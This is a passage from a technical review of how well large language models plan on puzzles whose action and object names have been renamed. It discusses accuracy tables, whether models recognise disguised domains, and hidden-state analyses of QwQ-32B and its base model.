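| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 0.48 | 0.19 | 40% | 1,162 | 9,200 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.96 | 0.35 | 36% | 3,633 | 16,186 |

Nemotron has the highest share in the table, at 40%, but its formatting errors make its ordinary score too low, which may inflate the share. QwQ-32B has the best accuracy on both versions.

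The most informative comparison is between three models derived from Qwen2.5-32B. The Instruct version, trained to follow instructions, solved none of the renamed puzzles. DeepSeek's distilled version, trained to imitate the traces of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, solved 8%. QwQ-32B, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, solved 35%. Size can't explain the differences, but trace length might, because the average length rises in the same order, from about 1,500 tokens to 8,500 to 16,000. Limiting QwQ-32B to 8,500 tokens would show how much of its lead over the distilled model remains.

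GPT-4.1, an ordinary model prompted to think step by step, kept a larger share of its accuracy than either of DeepSeek's distilled models, so the table doesn't divide neatly into reasoning models that succeed and ordinary models that fail. The next set of results shows that GPT-4.1's success did not extend to harder problems.

### Eight domains and much larger problems

Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested newer models for the 2026 version of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. PlanBench's standard BlocksWorld problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans take more than 1,000 steps. Because the tasks were new, the models can't have memorised their solutions, though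 they may well have learned about the domains.

Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt gave the rules and the task in PDDL, worked examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL, a standard validator, checked the plans. For the renamed condition, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string. For three of the models, the table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain they solved, first with ordinary names and then with random strings.

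| Domain | Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | restack blocks | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 |
| Floortile | paint a pattern on floor tiles | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 |
| Miconic | carry lift passengers to their floors | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers | collect samples and images on a planet | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 |
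| Sokoban | push boxes onto goal squares | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 |
| Transport | deliver packages by vehicle | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 |
| Total | | 245 → 231 | 205 → 152 | 157 → 93 |

After renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 94% as many tasks as before, GPT-5 74% and DeepSeek-R1 59%. The drop was also relatively small for two older Gemini models, with Gemini 3 Pro going from 233 solved tasks to 203 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 161 to 142. GPT-4.1 went from 20 to none.

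Conventional planning programs provide a reference point because renaming doesn't affect them. The best one in the study, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 tasks with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it with ordinary names and came within three tasks of it when the names were random strings.

Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved this robustness with many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so a higher limit might have reduced its loss of accuracy further.

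Small differences in the table mean little, because each model attempted each task once per condition and could solve it in one but miss it in the other by luck. With random strings instead of ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 Blocksworld tasks, up from 35. The random strings probably didn't make those problems easier. The losses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 occur in all eight domains and are too large and consistent for luck to explain.

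Random strings may also be an easy test for some models. They were by far the easiest naming for QwQ-32B, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94% might not hold for misleading words. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), Stephen Obadinma and Xiaodan Zhu searched for the worst case by training a small language model to invent names that make a target model fail. In each round, the small model proposes several vocabularies and the target attempts a problem written in each one. The small model is rewarded when the target's plan is wrong, and also for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. The resulting names cut planning performance by more than 70%, and they worked against models with different architectures. The target models still showed some understanding of the renamed domains, so the names seem to have hurt their planning more than their understanding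 of the rules.

### Did Gemini solve the old puzzles instead?

Corrêa and colleagues examined Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces on the renamed tasks and found that it consistently identified the original domain in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. The ordinary prompt states the domain's name several times, which would have revealed the domain if the name had stayed in the renamed version. Gemini's failure to identify four of the domains suggests that the name was removed.

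Gemini lost seven tasks both in the four domains it recognised and in the four it didn't. Its total fell from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains, keeping 93%, and from 141 to 134 in the others, keeping 95%. If recognition were the main reason for its success, it should have lost much more in the domains it didn't recognise. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recalling known domains can't fully explain its ability, and the 134 tasks solved without any sign of recognition are good evidence for that.

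The equal losses don't show that recognition was useless in the other four domains, however. Models differed greatly in how they coped with the same two groups of domains:

| Model | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 (93% kept) | 141 → 134 (95%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 (87%) | 128 → 112 (88%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 → 56 (89%) | 98 → 86 (88%) |
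| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 (59%) | 132 → 109 (83%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 (24%) | 107 → 81 (76%) |

Renaming lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 far more in the domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised than in the others. Perhaps those domains are harder to handle without familiar words, and Gemini avoided most of the loss by working out what they were. If so, recognition helped Gemini considerably in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but the equal losses hide this benefit. However, the models differ in many other ways, and nobody has reported how often GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 recognised these domains. DeepSeek-R1's traces are public, so a good next step would be to count how often it did. If it rarely identified Blocksworld or Sokoban, that would support the idea that recognition limited Gemini's losses.

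The groups also differ in difficulty. With ordinary names, Gemini solved 44 of 45 Childsnack tasks and all 45 Spanner tasks. Both domains involve repeating the same pattern of actions, and a model that finds tasks easy can have more trouble with the renamed versions and still solve nearly all of them. At least 22 of Gemini's 360 results must have changed between the two conditions to produce the domain totals, so chance gives the difference between the two groups' losses a margin of error of at least nine tasks either way. The data are compatible with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm from recognition.

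### Why a silent trace doesn't exclude recognition

The traces that Corrêa and colleagues read may have been incomplete. Google DeepMind's Bernd Bohnet, Michael Mozer and colleagues (2026) used the public interface for Gemini 3 Pro and note in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that it returns only a high-level summary of the model's thinking. If the same was true of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the summary could have omitted a passing remark in the reasoning that a task looks like Miconic.

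Even in a complete trace, a model may apply a familiar method without naming the puzzle it comes from. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used a well-known strategy of moving every block to the table and then building the goal. If it did the same when the names were random strings and never mentioned blocks, a reader couldn't tell whether it had remembered the strategy or worked it out. Recognition can also be partial. A model might see that Miconic is about picking things up and delivering them, which is most of what it needs to know, without realizing that the problem describes a lift.

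Asking the model afterwards which known domain the problem resembles would catch some cases where it recognized the domain without saying so. It would also catch cases where the model noticed the resemblance only when asked, so the result would be closer to an upper limit on how often the model recognizes the domain while solving the problem.

Changing a rule would give better evidence. Suppose putting a block on the table no longer made the block clear, and a separate fifth action was needed to do so. A model working from the stated rules would include the extra action, while one working from memories of BlocksWorld would tend to leave it out. This mistake would reveal recognition even if the trace never mentioned blocks. The experimenter would also need to run the altered puzzle with ordinary names, to measure how often the model makes the mistake when it almost certainly recognizes BlocksWorld.

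### Open recognition in QwQ-32B

When QwQ-32B recognised BlocksWorld behind the random strings, its traces matched each string to a familiar action. These traces were about 2,000 tokens long, compared with 15,000–20,000 for successful solutions under the other namings, and were shorter than its average trace on ordinary BlocksWorld.

Kharlapenko and colleagues take this as a sign that some version of Mystery BlocksWorld was in the model's training data. They may be right, but the model could also have recognised ordinary BlocksWorld from the structure of the rules, especially since the prompt still called the objects blocks. Random strings may even make this easier, because with a name like "tltezi" the model has only the preconditions and effects to interpret, whereas "plant" and "harvest" also suggest a garden.

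Kharlapenko and colleagues concluded that the model was really working out the solutions under the other namings, because those traces never mention BlocksWorld. The length of the traces is stronger evidence for this conclusion. A model that had recognised the puzzle near the start without mentioning it should have finished quickly, as QwQ-32B did with random strings. Traces eight times as long are hard to reconcile with early recognition, but they don't rule out late recognition or a vague sense of the puzzle's structure that shortens the search a little.

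Average trace lengths could also hide occasional recognition. If QwQ-32B recognised BlocksWorld in one puzzle out of ten under the "attack" naming, the average would barely change, but a plot of all the lengths would show a small cluster of short traces. Those traces would matter for the study of encodings, which uses correctly solved puzzles. Recognition should make success more likely, so they would be overrepresented in that sample.

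Recognition didn't restore all the lost accuracy. QwQ-32B solved 65% of the puzzles when they used random strings and 96% when they used ordinary names. It may have made mistakes when translating between the two vocabularies, or stopped its usual checking once it recognized the puzzle.

### Supplying the translation

Experimenters can also remove the need for recognition by telling the model what the renamed words mean. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati added a glossary to GPT-4's Mystery prompt that gave the BlocksWorld meaning of every action and fact. They also suggested that the model work in terms of blocks and reminded it to translate its answer back into the Mystery terms.

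With the glossary, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems. Without it, GPT-4 solved 4.3% when given a worked example and one problem out of 600 when not. The printed glossary prompt has no worked example, so the second figure is probably the better comparison, and it suggests that the glossary helped. But GPT-4 solved about 35% of the same problems in ordinary words. It could translate and could solve some BlocksWorld problems, but it mostly failed to do one after the other.

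Knowing which puzzle they face is therefore not enough for some models, which weakens the idea that recognition automatically restores ordinary performance. But GPT-4 may be a poor guide to reasoning models, which have room to write out a translation and check it. QwQ-32B's 65% with random strings suggests that reasoning models benefit much more from knowing the puzzle.

The same test on QwQ-32B would help show how much recognition contributes under the other namings. Each puzzle would need three prompts: the usual renamed one, the same prompt plus a sentence saying that the puzzle is BlocksWorld in disguise, and the renamed prompt plus the full glossary. If the extra sentence raised accuracy and shortened the traces, the model can't have been fully recognising the puzzle before. If the sentence changed nothing but the glossary helped, the model probably had trouble matching the words to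 their roles. If neither helped, either the model had already made the match or it couldn't use one, and the length of its original traces would help show which.

### Separating difficulty from vocabulary

A renamed problem may be hard because of its words or because the underlying puzzle is hard. Debnath and colleagues set out to measure these two kinds of difficulty separately in an October 2026 study. As they renamed more of the words in 40 BlocksWorld problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 40%.

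They defined structural difficulty as the length of the shortest plan. The best estimate of it, among those they tried, came from a standard tool of planning programs called $h_{\mathrm{add}}$, which ignores everything that actions make false. A fact that is already true costs nothing. Any other fact costs one action plus the costs of that action's preconditions, using the cheapest action that produces the fact:

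$$h(f) = \min_{o \,:\, f \in \mathrm{eff}^+(o)} \Big( 1 + \sum_{p \in \mathrm{pre}(o)} h(p) \Big).$$

The estimate for the whole problem is the sum of the costs of the goal facts.

In the earlier example, C starts on A, B is on the table, and the goal is A on C and B on A. Clearing A takes one action, unstacking C. Holding A then takes two actions in total, and putting it on C takes three. Holding B takes one action, and putting it on A takes three: one for the stacking, one for holding B and one for clearing A. The sum is six, the length of the shortest plan. Two errors happen to cancel out, since the calculation counts unstacking C twice and never counts putting it down.

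The estimates ranked problems in nearly the right order. Their rank correlation with the true shortest length (1 is a perfect ranking) was 0.89 for BlocksWorld, 0.92 for a separately generated set of Mystery problems and 0.98 for Logistics. These figures cover only problems that a simple search could solve in at most 12 steps.

The formula doesn't refer to names, so structural difficulty can't explain the lost accuracy on the 40 renamed problems. The model produced more badly formed actions and more actions whose preconditions didn't hold, but it never declined to answer.

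This is clear evidence that vocabulary matters by itself, but it comes from Qwen 2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model limited to 2,048 output tokens. QwQ-32B typically writes several times that much on a renamed puzzle before it starts to build a plan. The study therefore gives little evidence about how much of the lost accuracy a long reasoning trace can recover.

The method would transfer well to reasoning models. An experimenter could group the 300 four-block puzzles by the length of their shortest plans and compare the loss of accuracy at each length. If new names make every step a little less reliable, the share of accuracy kept should shrink as plans get longer. If the model's main problem is understanding the rules, that share should be about the same for short and long plans. A constant share would fit better with the idea that QwQ-32B spends the early part of a trace working out what each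 action does.

### BlocksWorld as a graph

In an April 2026 study, Bohnet and colleagues went beyond changing the words and rewrote BlocksWorld as a problem about a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. The table became a root node, the hand became a "transfer node" that can have only one item attached, and each block became a node attached to whatever it rests on. A clear block is a leaf, a node with nothing attached to it. The four actions became detaching a leaf from its parent, attaching it to another leaf, attaching it to the root and detaching it from the root.

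Recasting the problem as a graph hides more than renaming does. The ordinary version has separate predicates for "on", "on the table" and "holding", but the graph represents all three as arrows, so a model can't recover the original by matching words one to one. It has to work out from the rules that arrows from the root and the transfer node behave differently from the rest.

Gemini 3 Pro did well on both versions. In one series of problems, each tower contained one block that had to move to a new goal tower, and the number of these goal blocks grew from 4 to 220. In ordinary BlocksWorld, the model still produced the shortest possible plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks. In the graph version, it began to fail at around 90 and failed consistently after 150. In another series, the number and height of the towers and the number of goal blocks all grew together. There, the model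 solved some larger problems in the graph version than in BlocksWorld, but its errors also began at smaller sizes in the graph version.

Bohnet and colleagues describe the successful plans as almost always optimal. For the goal-block series, however, they report a success rate of about 58%, with 21% of problems solved optimally. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the model keeps to the shortest plan whenever it succeeds. The model's success on large graph problems doesn't depend on that claim.

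These results make it unlikely that Gemini 3 Pro needs words about blocks and tables to solve this kind of problem. They are weaker evidence that the model didn't recognize Blocksworld, because the graph still has the structure of a set of towers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could identify Blocksworld even when random strings replaced the names. The graph version also doesn't test whether a model can handle misleading names, because "detach", "attach", "root" and "leaf" accurately describe the graph and the model can rely on their usual meanings. A model might do well on it and still struggle with Mystery BlocksWorld, where "harvest" means putting something down.

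The study also offers evidence about how the model finds its plans. Successful attempts used about 47 thinking tokens per step of the shortest plan, in short and long problems alike. Bohnet and colleagues interpret this steady rate, along with trace summaries that list the blocks to be moved one after another, as signs that the model simulates the moves in sequence. QwQ-32B used far more tokens per step on Mystery BlocksWorld. Its traces averaged 16,186 tokens, which is more than 1,300 per step, since no four-block puzzle needs more than 12 steps. Most of that text can't be a simple run through the plan. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that in the first half of a typical trace, the model compares the start with the goal, works backwards and tries out actions before it begins to build and check full plans.

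Bohnet and colleagues also consider whether Gemini has something like an internal map of the towers, which would explain how it finds the right blocks in a shuffled list of facts. They leave this open because token counts and summaries aren't enough to settle it without access to the model's hidden states.

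## Comparing the encodings of one action under different names

Anyone can download QwQ-32B and record its hidden states, the vectors it computes, which outsiders can't do with Gemini. Kharlapenko and colleagues recorded them while the model worked on the renamed puzzles. This let them test whether an action's encoding is similar across its names and distinct from the encodings of other actions, the first two conditions for a name-independent encoding.

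### From a reasoning trace to an encoding

The method extends that of *ICLR* (2025), which found that a model's encodings of unrelated words came to form a grid as the model read a random walk. Every token in such a walk is a word of interest, but the action words in a reasoning trace appear irregularly among thousands of tokens of prose, so Kharlapenko and colleagues pooled the mentions from a batch of 40 traces.

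They chose a position $T$ in the traces, such as token 7,000, and searched the window of tokens just before it. (The description of the method gives a window of 100 tokens. The list of settings gives 200, a width intended to capture at least ten action mentions per batch.) They found every mention of an action in the window and added the token before it, so each mention of a two-token name covers three tokens. They then averaged the hidden states within each mention and across all mentions:

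$$r_a^{N,L,T} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \Big( \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{i \in s} h_i^{L} \Big).$$

Here $a$ is the action, $N$ is the naming and $L$ is the layer. $S$ is the set of mentions, $s$ is the token positions in one mention, and $h_i^L$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $L$. The researchers repeated the calculation every 200 tokens and at every layer, for the predicates as well as the actions.

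The four encodings in a naming have a lot in common, because all four words name moves in the same puzzle and appear in the same kind of text. Following *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), they removed this common part by subtracting the mean over the set $A$ of actions:

$$\tilde r_a^{N,L,T} = r_a^{N,L,T} - \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a' \in A} r_{a'}^{N,L,T}.$$

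The five predicates have their own mean. Averaging the centred encodings over the set $\mathcal{N}$ of namings gives the cross-naming average:

$$\bar r_a^{L,T} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|} \sum_{N \in \mathcal{N}} \tilde r_a^{N,L,T}.$$

The everyday meanings of "attack", "illuminate" and "swim" are largely unrelated, so averaging the encodings for the pick up action should mostly cancel those meanings and leave whatever the words share in the puzzle. Kharlapenko and colleagues excluded the random strings, which had led QwQ-32B to recognise BlocksWorld, leaving 14 namings.

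Including the extra token before the action's name makes the encodings harder to interpret. The hidden state just before "attack" reflects the preceding text and the model's prediction of what comes next, not the word itself. This state is a sensible place to look for the choice of a move, but it makes up half of the encoding for a one-token name and only a third for a two-token name. It also makes the encodings more sensitive to neighbouring words, which could make them similar across namings. Calculating the encodings with and without the extra token would show how much it affects the results.

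### An example in two dimensions

The real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but this invented example uses two to show the arithmetic. The mean of the raw encodings is (6, 4) under the first naming and (−1, 5) under the second.

| Role | First naming | Centred | Second naming | Centred | Cross-naming average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up | attack (8, 3) | (2, −1) | illuminate (1, 6) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
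| put down | succumb (4, 4) | (−2, 0) | silence (−3, 5) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| stack | overcome (5, 7) | (−1, 3) | distill (0, 6) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| unstack | feast (7, 2) | (1, −2) | divest (−2, 3) | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) |

Similarity is measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Before centring, "attack" has a similarity of 0.91 with "succumb" and only 0.50 with "illuminate", because the encodings of "attack" and "succumb" both come from the first naming and share a large common part. After centring, the similarity of "attack" is −0.89 with "succumb", 0.60 with "illuminate" and 0.32 with "distill", so the centred encodings correctly match "attack" to "illuminate" in the other naming.

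### How the encodings change during a trace

Kharlapenko and colleagues compared the encodings from the "attack" naming at 2,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 tokens with the encodings from the other namings throughout their traces. For the encodings taken at 4,000 tokens or later, the similarity between words for the same action rose substantially and levelled off at around 7,000 tokens. It was always higher than the similarity between words for different actions. It typically levelled off when the model moved from examining single actions to combining them into sequences.

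Using several reference points makes this result more convincing. With the 7,000-token encodings alone, a rise until 7,000 tokens might only show that text from the same stage of a trace produces similar hidden states. The 2,000-token encodings didn't show the same rise, perhaps because they still mostly reflected the ordinary meanings of the words.

The similarity also depends on the layer. The researchers plotted the encodings from 7,000 tokens in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In deeper layers, the points clustered by role, so the different words for "pick up" lay together. The clusters separated at around layers 20 to 30 of QwQ-32B's 64. The similarity curves come from layer 40, after the separation had settled, and layer 30 gave much the same results.

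A matching test would show how well the clusters separate in the full space, which a two-dimensional plot can't do. For each naming, an experimenter would compare its four encodings with the average encoding of each role across the other 13 namings, then choose the best of the 24 ways to pair them up. Guessing would get all four roles right in fewer than one of the 14 namings on average, so success in ten or twelve would be clear evidence that the model encodes actions by role.

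Ordinary BlocksWorld provides another comparison. Kharlapenko and colleagues extracted encodings of the familiar action words from ordinary traces and compared them with the cross-naming averages from the renamed puzzles. The similarity started near zero and rose substantially over the first 3,500 tokens. (They did this only for actions, because mentions of predicates are hard to find in the ordinary traces.)

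The low starting point counts against the idea that QwQ-32B solves renamed puzzles by simply giving "attack" the everyday meaning of "pick up". If it did, the familiar words should resemble the averages from the beginning, but both kinds of word seem to take on something new as the model works on a puzzle. This doesn't exclude recognition, which could also lead to matching encodings. The last part of the curve needs caution because ordinary traces average 3,633 tokens, so many end before 3,500 and the final points come disproportionately from the longer ones.

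Four other models gave similar curves: DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen-32B, Llama Nemotron 49B, and the instruct and base versions of ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B. In all four, the encodings moved towards the cross-naming averages and levelled off at around 7,000 tokens, though the base version of Seed-OSS was slightly slower than the instruct version. DeepSeek's distilled model and Nemotron solved far fewer of the renamed puzzles than QwQ-32B did, so models with similar curves can evidently differ widely in how many puzzles they solve.

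Part of the rise could come from better measurement. An encoding based on ten mentions is noisier than one based on a hundred, and noise makes vectors less similar. Suppose two namings have identical true encodings, but single mentions scatter around them with a variance 20 times the encoding's squared length. The measured similarity would be about 0.33 with ten mentions per naming and 0.83 with a hundred. If later windows contain more action words, the curve would rise even if the encodings didn't change. Using the same number of mentions at every point would remove this effect.

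### Centred encodings sum to zero

Subtracting the mean forces the four centred encodings in a naming to add up to zero. Take any vector $x$, such as the encoding of "attack", and compare it with the centred encodings from another naming $M$:

$$\sum_{b \in A} x \cdot \tilde r_b^{M} = x \cdot \sum_{b \in A} \tilde r_b^{M} = 0.$$

If the four encodings in $M$ have equal lengths, the four cosines also add up to zero. One of them is for the same action and three are for different actions, so

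$$\text{average different-action similarity} = -\frac{\text{same-action similarity}}{3}.$$

When the same-action similarity rises from 0 to 0.6, the average different-action similarity has to fall from 0 to −0.2. In the two-dimensional example, where the lengths vary, "attack" has a similarity of 0.60 with "illuminate" and an average of −0.19 with the other three words.

Kharlapenko and colleagues treat the increasingly negative similarity between different actions as a sign that the model actively distinguishes them. But much of that fall results from the rise in the other curve, so the two curves aren't independent evidence. Their comparison of actions with predicates isn't independent evidence either, because the average similarity over all such pairs is zero whenever the vectors have equal lengths.

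The rise in same-action similarity is still informative. If the encodings in two namings were unrelated, centring them wouldn't make "attack" resemble "illuminate", and the expected similarity would be zero. Centring also doesn't explain the clusters by role, because it can balance four points around the origin but can't line up the roles across 14 namings. The similarities between individual pairs of different actions are informative too, since they can vary within the constraint. A four-by-four table of similarities for each stage of the trace would be more useful than a single average. It would show, for example, whether the model separates stack from unstack later than it separates either from pick up.

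The reported different-action similarity of about +0.2 in the comparison with the "attack" naming is hard to reconcile with centring. The researchers attribute it to the closeness of stack and unstack, but if those two are close to each other, centring pushes the remaining actions away from them.

Unequal lengths can't easily explain the number either. Let $v_1, \dots, v_4$ be the centred encodings in one naming, $n_i$ their lengths and $u_i = v_i/n_i$ the same vectors scaled to length 1, and let $v_1$ be the longest. Since the $v_i$ sum to zero,

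$$\Big\lVert \sum_i u_i \Big\rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_i \Big(1 - \frac{n_i}{n_1}\Big) u_i \Big\rVert \le 4 - \frac{\sum_i n_i}{n_1} \le 2.$$

The last step holds because $v_1$ is minus the sum of the other three vectors, so it can't be longer than the sum of their lengths. The 16 cosines between two namings add up to the dot product of two such sums, which is at most 4, so the average different-action similarity can't exceed $(1 - \text{same-action similarity})/3$. An average of +0.2 would require a same-action similarity of 0.4 or less and, even then, an unusual arrangement of vectors.

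The researchers may have centred the encodings in this comparison over a larger set, such as actions and predicates together, or not centred them at all. If so, the gap between the two curves would measure convergence better than the height of the upper one.

### An average that includes the encoding itself

A different problem arises when researchers compare an encoding with a cross-naming average that includes it. Suppose that 14 encodings $x_1, \dots, x_{14}$ have length 1 and are unrelated, so that the cosine between any two is zero. Their average has length $1/\sqrt{14}$, and its dot product with $x_1$ is $1/14$, because $x_1$ contributes to the average and the other encodings add nothing in its direction. The cosine is

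$$\frac{1/14}{1/\sqrt{14}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{14}} \approx 0.27.$$

So the method gives a same-action similarity of 0.27 even when the namings have nothing in common. Centring also lowers the different-action similarity to about −0.09, because four unrelated encodings of equal length have a typical similarity of −1/3 with each other once they are centred. The curves are then 0.36 apart without any convergence.

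Leaving the naming out of its own average solves the problem. If every pair of namings has the same similarity $\rho$, the two methods give

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 13\rho}{14}} \quad \text{and} \quad \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{13}{1 + 12\rho}},$$

with the naming included and left out, respectively.

| Similarity between two namings | With an average that includes the naming | With an average of the other 13 |
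|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The inflation is greatest when the namings have little in common and small when they are clearly similar. Both columns are higher than the pairwise similarity because averaging also cancels some of the differences between the other namings, which is a legitimate benefit of the method.

Including the naming in the average can also change the shape of the curve. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared encodings from the whole trace with averages taken at 7,000 tokens. The encoding of "attack" at 7,000 tokens is probably more similar to its encoding at 6,800 than to its encoding at 2,000. The measured similarity would therefore rise to 0.27 at 7,000 tokens even if the namings were unrelated. But it should fall afterwards, so this effect doesn't fully explain a curve that levels off.

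This problem affects QwQ-32B's curves that use cross-naming averages, and all the similar curves for DeepSeek's distilled model, Nemotron and Seed-OSS. It doesn't affect the comparison between the "attack" naming and the others, or the one with ordinary BlocksWorld, whose encodings aren't part of the averages. The main result for QwQ-32B doesn't depend on the mistake, because the unaffected comparisons also show a substantial rise. The evidence from the other models is weaker until someone recalculates it with the naming left out. The researchers can do this with the encodings they already have, without new traces.

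### The base model reads the same traces

The comparison with QwQ-32B's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, also avoids the averaging problem, and it changes what the convergence can explain. Qwen2.5-32B solved none of the renamed puzzles. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran both models on the same traces, all written by QwQ-32B, and extracted the encodings the same way.

The two models gave nearly the same results. In both, the encodings of words for the same action became more similar across namings, and encodings from ordinary BlocksWorld moved towards those from the renamed puzzles. These changes were slightly slower in the base model, which the researchers attribute to it reading text unlike its own. Both models read the same words, so differences in the number of mentions can't explain the similar results.

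The base model can therefore form these encodings from the text alone, without reasoning training. In the word-grid task, ordinary models also adapt their encodings to the context, and Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that such adaptation is a general property of language models. In their view, reasoning models differ because they naturally produce the long text that the adaptation requires.

*Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, supports the idea that the text matters more than the model reading it. The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen2.5-7B family on logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. They trained probes to predict the correct answer from the last hidden state, first after the question alone and then at later points in the reasoning. Post-training only slightly improved the accuracy of the probes applied before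 the model began to write. On the hardest true-or-false version of one logic puzzle, it raised the probes' accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 30 points for the written answers.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the instruction-tuned model reasoning written by other models. Its hidden states then resembled those of the model that wrote the text more than those it produced with its own reasoning. Strings of dots, repeated copies of the question and reasoning about unrelated problems didn't help, so the benefit didn't come from extra computation alone. Reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 also improved the hidden states of the base model.

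These probes were used to detect the answer to a problem rather than the role of a word, and a trace may state the answer outright. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) tested this by giving models increasingly long portions of another model's reasoning. When the receiving model had to answer immediately, its success on competition mathematics depended largely on whether the answer was already in the text. When it could continue reasoning, partial traces helped across the tests. This is less of a problem for the encodings of actions, because QwQ-32B is usually still searching for a plan at 7,000 tokens.

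### Producing the trace or using the encodings

The base-model result leaves two main ways QwQ-32B could be better than Qwen2.5-32B. It might produce more useful traces, or it might make better use of the encodings that both models form when they read a trace.

On the renamed puzzles, Qwen2.5-32B's average response ended long before the point where the encodings level off, while QwQ-32B's continued well past it. Reasoning models also write more on other tasks, though the difference in length is usually smaller. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, five distilled reasoning models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models.

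*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that an opening word such as "Okay" can lead a base model to reason and moves its hidden states towards those for reasoning traces in its training data. Opening with "Problem" moved the hidden states towards those for another group of texts about reasoning, but the model then answered only 6.3% of questions correctly. Its hidden states resembled those for text about reasoning even when it never calculated an answer.

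Trace length alone can't explain success on the renamed puzzles either. DeepSeek's distilled model wrote enough on average to reach the point where its encodings level off, but still failed most of the puzzles. Its traces may have contained worse reasoning, or it may have used its encodings less.

Two models can share a representation that only one of them uses. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, when a model abandons its current line of reasoning and tries another. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model derived from it on the same traces and recorded the hidden states shortly before each change of direction. For each model, they calculated the difference between the average of these states and the overall average. The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

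Adding either vector to the reasoning model's hidden states made it write words like "wait" much more often, but neither vector had this effect on the base model. Random noise also increased backtracking in the reasoning model, but much less. The base model therefore had the representation but did not use it to backtrack, and reasoning training seems to have connected the two. It is still unclear what the vector represents. In a shorter account of the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues report that they looked for a link with uncertainty but reached no firm conclusion.

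In planning, too, both models could represent "attack" as pick up, with only QwQ-32B using that to choose a legal move. The convergence curves can't test this. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried steering the base model with encodings from the reasoning traces and saw no noticeable improvement, but the base model broke down when it had to continue such long texts, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could use the encodings.

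QwQ-32B may also have learned more than when to use its base model's existing abilities. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that reasoning models learn when to use abilities their base models already have. They built hybrids of base and reasoning models. The base model wrote the text, but where the two models disagreed about the next token, a classifier used the reasoning model's hidden states to choose a type of reasoning step. The researchers then added a vector to the base model's hidden states to encourage that step.

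For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap in accuracy between the base and reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-32B as the base model and QwQ-32B as the reasoning model, they recovered only 29%, 14% and 16% on the three sets. With Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, another reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5-32B, they recovered 94%, 60% and 49%, so the base model's size can't explain the low figures for QwQ-32B.

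Venhoff and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B learned from examples of reasoning before its reinforcement learning, and that these examples may have taught it new kinds of reasoning step or changed the ones it had. They also say their method may have failed to find the right vectors. In either case, the results make it risky to assume that QwQ-32B differs from its base model only in writing more.

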